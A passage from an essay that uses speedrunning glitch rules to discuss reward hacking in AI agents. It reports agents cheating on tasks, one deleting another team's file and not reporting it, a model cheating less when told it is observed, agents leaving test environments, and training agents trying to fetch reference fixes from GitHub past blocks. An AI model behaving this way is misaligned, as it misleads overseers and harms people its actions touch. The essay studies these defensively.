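Models released since then differ widely in how often they cheat. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, using 20 models and 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. At the other extreme, Hamza Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 per cent.

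All of these models can presumably understand an ordinary task, so differences in understanding seem unlikely to explain a nearly eightyfold range. Differences in training are a more plausible cause. AISI reached a similar view after finding no clear link between a model's capability and its rate of cheating.

Gray Swan's definition of cheating is broad. In one example that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it. This resembles the checkpoint loop or the flipped Lego block more than a sequence break, and carelessness could explain it as easily as a decision to ignore the other team.

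A low rate of cheating is also hard to interpret if the model can tell that it is in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong writer peralice (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment with a tempting shortcut, which it took in 34 per cent of runs. When peralice added to the prompt that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same addition only lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, from 57 to 53 per cent.

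peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, the simplest explanation is that Fable 5.2 knew which behaviour an observer would object to and avoided it when the prompt mentioned an observer. Another possibility is that the line worked as a clue to what the task was about, in which case it helped Fable 5.2 to understand the request. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that models cannot train on them, but this does not stop a model from recognising that it is in a test.

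Agents can also be wrong about whether a situation is real. In mid-2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments and reached the systems of real organisations. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI was not sure when the agent in one incident understood that its actions were real.

### Giving permission during training

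Whether a model understands that a shortcut is unintended may also affect what it learns from taking one. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of models that learned to hack their tasks during reinforcement learning. According to Rogero's summary, learning to hack drastically increased other unwanted behaviour, including deception, disrupting monitoring systems and sabotaging safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks.

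One possible explanation for why a programming shortcut can lead to sabotage is that, if a model understands that its developers do not want the shortcut, each reward for taking it also reinforces acting against their wishes. The corridor agent could not have learned to act against its developers' wishes in this way.

The study's most successful remedy, inoculation prompting, fits this explanation. Developers tell the model during training that hacking the task is acceptable, then leave that instruction out when people use the model. The model still learns to hack, but with permission. In the study, this largely prevented the hacking from spreading to deception and sabotage. Rogero adds that why it works is poorly understood, and that MacDiarmid and colleagues recommend combining it with other safeguards.

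The instruction permitting the hack is roughly like declaring an any% category in speedrunning. Any% allows wall clips, so a runner who practises them is not practising dishonesty and has no reason to start splicing videos. Similarly, a model that hacks a task after receiving permission is following its instructions, so the reward does not teach it to defy them. This comparison is an interpretation that the experiments did not test.

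Inoculation gives a model permission to hack but does not teach it to do the task properly, just as declaring an any% category does not make runners better at playing without glitches. Developers still have to find and repair the faults that the model exploits.

The unwanted behaviour can also return after training. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained models on data that tended to make them identify as Hitler, adding an inoculation instruction to answer personal questions as a well-known 20th-century person might. Without that instruction, none of the trained models identified as Hitler, but 90 per cent did when the researchers restored it, and slight rewordings also brought the behaviour back. With no special prompt, the models gave other harmful answers 2 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for models trained without inoculation, but some test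 prompts raised the rate to 13 per cent. With another inoculation instruction, even a harmless-looking request to act as an "HHH" (helpful, honest and harmless) model significantly increased harmful answers.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Prompts revived the behaviour most strongly when they produced internal activity in the model similar to that produced by the original instruction. This similarity predicted a prompt's effect better than similarity in wording alone.

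*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested a newer version of the method, which uses an invented word to mark when bad behaviour is allowed. Prompts containing the word still made the model behave worse, and prompts that negated the permission often did too, although the effect varied widely between training runs. A runner who hears that a race is not any% will stop using the banned glitches, but merely mentioning the permission could make these models behave worse.

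## Can the intended route be written down and enforced?

o3 still hacked when told to use only the methods a task's designer intended, and lists of prohibitions have reduced but not ended cheating by other models. Speedrunners face a similar problem whenever they write rules for a glitchless category. Players of *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time* have competed in one since at least 2013, and their rules still open with a statement that there is "such a gray area" in what counts as a glitch.

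### A vote instead of a definition

The players settled the matter by voting. TASVideos reproduces the rules of the category, Glitchless Any%, alongside a tool-assisted run from 2023. The rules list 26 allowed techniques and 29 banned ones. For example, Link may use a bomb's blast to lengthen a jump, but he may not clip through a wall. The organisers call the list imperfect and give one principle behind it: "If the means are not a glitch, neither are the ends." A runner who uses only allowed techniques may therefore skip any part of the game, however important.

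Banning glitches in Ocarina of Time has some odd results. Going out of bounds is legal if no banned technique got Link there, so runners climb onto the edge of the map and hop along it to the top of Death Mountain. But the rules forbid a trick in one version of the game that lets a player hurt the boss Bongo Bongo by dropping a bomb from the room above. The boss starts so far below the player that the program does not update him. The areas where he can take damage stay at the coordinates 0, 0, 0, and the bomb hits them there. The player only drops a bomb, so nobody could classify this as a glitch without knowing how the program handles distant objects.

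Some entries also require the judgement that a list ought to make unnecessary. The rules forbid keeping a switch pressed "longer than it should" and unloading an object that "clearly should be loaded", so someone still has to decide what should have happened.

The list has changed a lot over time. An older version, on ZeldaSpeedRuns' *Ocarina of Time* leaderboard page, bans going out of bounds but lets Link open underwater chests in his Iron Boots. The later rules reverse both decisions. The older version also bans some results regardless of technique, such as rescuing a group of carpenters while Link is a child, and anything questionable that it leaves out is "probably banned". The best time on that page is 3 hours 35 minutes, from May 2017. By February 2023, the record under the newer rules was 2 hours 12 minutes. Runners had surely improved, but permission to leave the map probably explains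 much of the difference.

Kotaku describes a dispute over a trick found by a glitch hunter called Rosewater, in which a bomb throws the young Link off a high platform and a swing of his sword lets him clear a large gate. The trick saved four to five minutes and used no unintended mechanic, but it took Link somewhere he could not normally go as a child. According to a runner called Makai, Japanese players judged both the technique and its result, while Western players judged only the technique. Players also disagreed about whether "out of bounds" meant anywhere Link was never supposed to be or anywhere beyond the normal confines of the map.

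Daniel Baamonde, then the record holder, favoured two sets of rules, and the game now has both. In the second category, Glitchless All Main Quests, runners must complete all eight main dungeons and several other tasks, such as feeding a fish to the giant Jabu-Jabu before entering his belly. Baamonde made tool-assisted runs for both categories, and TASVideos lists them at about 2 hours 4 minutes and 3 hours 27 minutes.

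All Main Quests comes closest to writing down the intended route, using compulsory checkpoints like the rewards for entering each room in the earlier example. But the checkpoints did not replace the list of bans, which grew from 29 entries to 41.

### Four theories of what to allow

Ricksand looks for a principle that could replace the vote. He wants one that permits exploits, such as letting Link die to move him across the map, but excludes glitches and cheat codes. Three of his candidates come from the philosophy of sport.

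Formalism holds that a game is nothing more than its rules. If a video game's rules are its code, formalism permits every glitch and cheat code, which is the same problem Scully-Blaker's explicit rules have. Formalism also has trouble with ordinary sport, because if a person who breaks the rules is no longer playing, it makes little sense to penalise them as a player.

Conventionalism adds the customs that players accept. It can justify almost any category, including a glitchless one with no cheat codes, because the players agreed to it. But for the same reason, nobody can use it to criticise an agreement. The same run could be a record one year and invalid the next, as the changes to the *Ocarina* list show.

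Under interpretivism, whether a move is allowed depends on what the game is for and which skills it should test. This rules out a code for invincibility in a game about avoiding damage. But on the best interpretation of most games, finishing quickly is not the point, so the theory would rule out speedrunning itself. Ricksand tries applying it to one mechanic at a time instead. Running past an enemy is then acceptable, because the running mechanic does not oblige anyone to fight. But this version still excludes too many exploits. For example, it rules out dying as a way to travel, because dying is plainly something to avoid.

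His own proposal, drawn from the philosophy of fiction, is that a technique is acceptable if it does not contradict what is true in the game's fictional world. Explosions push people in Hyrule, the setting of *Ocarina of Time*, so Link may ride the blast of a bomb. No law of nature there makes him visit the dungeons in a particular order, so he may break the sequence. He may not pass through solid walls, because that would contradict what is true in Hyrule.

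| Theory | Clipping through a wall | Riding a bomb blast | Skipping a dungeon by ordinary movement | Invincibility code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formalism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conventionalism | If players agree | If players agree | If players agree | If players agree |
| Interpretivism, one mechanic at a time | No | No | Yes | No |
| Fictional truth | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The last row matches what Ricksand wanted, but his test has gaps. It does not work for abstract games, which have no fictional world. A fan could also argue that Link's glitches are magic, to which Ricksand replies that a fair interpretation should not add things the work does not support. The test would invalidate many runs now on the leaderboards, which he accepts for the sake of a firmer principle. Saving and reloading to change Link's position, which the older *Ocarina* rules allow, is especially hard to classify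 because saving is not part of the game's fiction.

Ricksand also considers judging techniques by skill or beauty. A skill test would ban the Holy Water in *Devil May Cry*, an item designed to kill every enemy on the screen. A beauty test would ban a glitch in *The Wind Waker* that the player prepares by crouching and standing up 70 times.

The fictional-truth test, if applied to trained agents, would catch gaps in the dynamics but miss gaps in the reward. Passing through a solid wall in *Sonic* contradicts the way that world works. The test would allow the loop in *CoastRunners*, because a boat can circle a lagoon without contradicting anything. Objecting to the loop requires arguing that the game is a race, which is an interpretivist argument.

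### From a ban to separate labels

Speed Demos Archive originally avoided these arguments because its owner, known as Radix, accepted "in-bounds runs only". This rule excluded Alastair Campbell's 2006 run of *Metroid Prime 2*. Campbell then administered the site for fourteen months, and he recalls on Speed Demos Archive that he often defended the policy that kept his own run out. Later administrators relaxed the policy, and he submitted the run in 2009 under a separate category.

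Speed Demos Archive's *Rules* treat leaving the game world as an ordinary part of any%, and runners are expected to use any glitch that saves time. Separate labels mark runs that skip whole dungeons and runs that skip nearly everything, for example by jumping to the credits.

Most of the remaining bans cover changing or inspecting a game from outside, practices that runners generally reject. They also cover pressing up and down at the same time, which a normal controller prevents. A moderator can apply these bans without deciding what the designers intended. Cheat codes need a separate rule because players can often enter them with the controller.

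### What developers do about skips

Developers can do more than moderators because they can change the game. Scully-Blaker sorts developers' responses to speedrunning into prevention, compromise and endorsement, and finds prevention the most common. Large companies often release a patch soon after runners find a serious glitch.

Nintendo's remake of *The Wind Waker* lacked super swimming and added the Swift Sail, an item that made the boat faster. Players had complained for years about how long sailing took. A quicker intended route gives people less reason to leave it, and in the earlier calculation it would raise the success rate a wall clip needs to be worth trying. But the sail was still much slower than super swimming, so runners would have kept using the glitch if they could.

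Scully-Blaker uses *A Hat in Time* as an example of compromise because its makers were willing to leave in glitches that ordinary players were unlikely to trigger. Leaving them in is sensible when most players are not looking for glitches. Rarity offers less protection in AI training, where an agent may make millions of attempts and the reward reinforces any glitch that happens to raise its score.

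Endorsement means designing a game for speedrunners. Scully-Blaker thinks this has not worked, partly because glitches are unintended by definition, so nobody can design one, and partly because runners would depart from whatever route the designer planned for them. His argument applies to glitches but not to every skip, since the developers of *Metroid Dread* seem to have planned for players who got the bombs early.

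Retro Studios, which made *Metroid Prime*, had no single clear attitude to sequence breaking. In *Interview with LeRoy Strauss*, a fan site asked Strauss, who worked at Retro, whether the team was annoyed or flattered by it. He said that he was flattered and that the players should become testers for Nintendo. Yet later releases of the game blocked some of the best-known breaks. Strauss did not know whether Retro or Nintendo had asked for this and guessed that it was a bit of both. He left Nintendo and the design team to decide whether the sequel would allow such things as "secrets... or accidents".

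Players got round the new limit on the dash jump, but the invisible wall in the Furnace is a firmer barrier because it checks whether Samus has the Spider Ball, regardless of how she reached the tunnel.

### Agents as game testers

Developers have to find a shortcut before they can repair it, and trained agents can help. Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues tested this at the game company Electronic Arts in *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They built a small level in which one wall looked solid but had no collision surface. A scripted tester followed a premade map of walkable ground, so it went round the wall and missed the fault. An RL agent, rewarded for moving towards a goal and penalised for moving away, learned to walk straight through the wall.

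Bergdahl and colleagues point out that such agents have "no prior understanding" of how people are supposed to play. This helped here, though it is a drawback in most uses of AI. In a second level, they added five places where a player would get stuck, and the agents' final positions revealed all five. The system took about 30,000 actions per second, which they equate to 3,000 human players making ten actions each.

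The researchers had planted these faults in small levels, so we can infer little from the results about how many unknown faults an agent would find in a finished game. The agents covered the first level evenly early in training but settled on a nearly optimal path by the end. Such an agent is likely to reveal the most rewarding fault and neglect the others until that one is fixed, so developers would have to repair the level and retrain the agent, perhaps many times.

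Cook and colleagues also note that testers mainly look for errors that spoil the game for players, whereas the glitches speedrunners value may be harmless to everyone else. Someone preparing a game for AI training has to worry about both kinds, because any glitch that increases the agent's reward can change what it learns.

### Why one trick is hard to forbid

Cook and colleagues point out, in discussing the spike jump in *Celeste*, that one technique can take many forms. This makes a trick hard to penalise even once developers know about it. Suppose a program chooses among 64 button combinations at six points in an attempt, as in the earlier example, and a trick depends on only three of those choices. The other three can be anything, so 64³, or 262,144, different sequences perform the same trick. Banning only the one that a researcher happened to see would leave the other 262,143 available.

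A ban on the effect would cover every method of producing it. For example, the program could end the attempt if the character passed through the spikes. But the researcher would have to define the effect precisely enough to catch every version without stopping legitimate play. The *Ocarina* players had the same problem with clipping and going out of bounds.

### Blocking the answers in software tasks

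The same difficulty arises in training agents to write software. Many training tasks come from real projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The agent receives a project as it was before someone fixed a bug, and it earns a reward if its own fix passes the tests. But the project's later history contains the human fix, and an agent that finds it can copy it.

The Qwen team at Alibaba removed the usual traces of that later history from its tasks. As training went on, according to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), agents began trying to reconnect their copy of the project to GitHub or to download its history in other ways. The team did not want to cut off the network altogether, because agents also use it for legitimate purposes such as reading documentation and installing packages.

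Instead, the team blocked any command that contained both a link to the project and a word associated with network access, then sent the agent a message saying what it was not allowed to do. After inspecting the agents' attempts by hand, the team concluded that the block had effectively eliminated the hacking. The rule bans a technique by its outward form, so it works only as long as agents do not find a form it misses, and the team would need to keep checking for one.

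The team also compared benchmark scores during training with and without the stronger block. Without it, the agent learned to retrieve the correct answers as it became more capable, so a rising score was no longer evidence that it was getting better at repairing software. With the block, the agent's average attempt at a problem grew from 50 to 130 turns.

*SWE-Master* (2026) reports a different result for a similar block, whose removal slightly lowered the agent's performance. The paper's explanation is that the agent was not very good at retrieving answers, so it did better when it tried to solve the problem. Similarly, the wall clip in the earlier example was worse than the intended route if it failed too often. The same shortcut might be worthwhile for a stronger agent, so a developer who saw no benefit from the block could be wrong to remove it.

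Hiding only the answer may not be enough either. *AuraForge* (2026) describes an attempt to remove only the parts of a project's history that contained the reference solution. Agents kept exploiting the remaining history, because programmers usually develop a feature through many changes, and the changes left in place still contained clues. Agents also recovered finished code from copies installed on the same machine, including one in the software that ran the agent. *AuraForge* therefore blocks access to the internet and to package installation tools while an agent is working.

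*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) takes isolation further. Its test environment has no outside network and no future history, so "the local machine is the only place left to mine". It also records the agents' actions and every decision to grant or refuse permission, so researchers can look for cheating that the barriers did not prevent. This isolation resembles the rules at Speed Demos Archive, which limit how a player reaches the program. However, programmers normally work with a network, and an agent trained without one gets no practice at using it properly.

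### When there is no intended route

All these barriers depend on an honest solution existing. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, a speculative essay from 2026, gives two examples of carefully made tests that did not always have one. Epoch AI found errors in about a third of the official answers to FrontierMath, its difficult mathematics test. OpenAI found that 18.8 per cent of the tasks it audited in a well-known software benchmark tested for features their descriptions did not mention. If a developer trained an agent on such tasks, correct work could go unrewarded, and the agent might get the reward only by discovering what the grader would accept.

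The essay adds that a training environment may give no reward for reporting that a task is impossible. An agent then learns to keep trying and has more reason to exploit any fault it finds. The writer has no direct evidence that this is a major cause of reward hacking in current models, but the incentive is easy to see. A speedrunner who abandons a bad attempt loses only the time already spent, and nobody expects a runner to finish a category that turns out to be impossible.

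Even perfect enforcement might leave a tendency to hack. The essay cites an experiment in which researchers collected programming solutions from a model that had permission to tailor its code to particular tests. They removed every solution that did so and trained a model on the rest, this time without giving permission. The trained model still hacked its tasks far more often than before. The remaining solutions were honest, but the model that wrote them had presumably considered the shortcut in some of its reasoning.

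### A glitch detector for every game

*Speedrun ruiner research idea*, a 2024 post on LessWrong, proposes a tool that would watch the memory of any game and stop glitches as they happened, making separate lists of bans unnecessary. The post argues that if the tool worked on games in general, it would probably also help protect the training of AI systems, short of superintelligent ones. In both cases, the tool has to stop players who break the game without punishing those who are very good at it.

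The post includes a scoring scheme for judging the tool on a given game:

- The tool scores −1 if it makes the game unplayable.
- It gains 10 points, multiplied by the importance of the glitch, for each glitch it blocks.
- It loses 5 points, multiplied by the benefit to the player, for each clever but fair action it blocks.
- It loses points if people have to spend a long time recording glitch-free runs for it to learn from, compared with the time needed to discover the glitch.
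- If the tool slows the game down, its score is multiplied by the proportion of frames dropped.

The scheme tolerates quite a few false alarms. If every glitch and every fair trick has a weight of 1, a tool could block two fair tricks for each glitch and still break even. The last rule also mistakenly multiplies the score by the proportion of frames dropped, when the writer presumably meant the proportion kept. A tool that made the game drop 90 per cent of its frames would keep 90 per cent of a positive score, while one that dropped 10 per cent would keep only 10 per cent. A program trained to maximise this score would therefore be rewarded for slowing the game.

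The writer posted the idea 20 minutes after having it, giving an 80 per cent chance that it is worth trying, a 25 per cent chance that a general tool is possible, and a 50 per cent chance that the methods would transfer well to AI training. When a reader called it practically impossible, the writer suggested automatically finding where a game stores the player's position, score and inventory, then watching for sudden changes. That might catch a character jumping across the map, but it could also stop a deathwarp, which runners regard as fair, and it would miss an agent that circled a lagoon at normal speed.

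Another reader objected that the detector was either impossible or unnecessary. Developers already train AI systems on people's ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. If this method can teach a system a fuzzy category such as "glitch", developers can use it to train the agent directly, and if it cannot, the detector will not work either. At most, the detector would make the training cheaper.

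The writer conceded that this might be right but replied that a tool that works differently could have different strengths and weaknesses, which would make it worth adding to other safeguards that take little effort. This is a reasonable answer if the detector detects things that human raters miss, such as a changed number in memory, which a person watching the screen may not see. But a detector trained only on the same people's ratings would probably miss the same things they do.

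A third objection was that some behaviour resembling a glitch is valuable. The reader imagined a very powerful AI giving people wonderful experiences in virtual worlds. A detector might treat this as cheating, since the AI would be replacing people's normal sensory input, but the reader thought forbidding it would make the future much worse. The writer replied that the tool was not meant for an AI too powerful for people to stop. The reader doubted that developers could separate the two cases, because strong optimisers tend to become that powerful by default.

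The same problem can arise with far less powerful systems. A detector trained to recognize fair play from ordinary human games of Go might well have blocked AlphaGo's Move 37.
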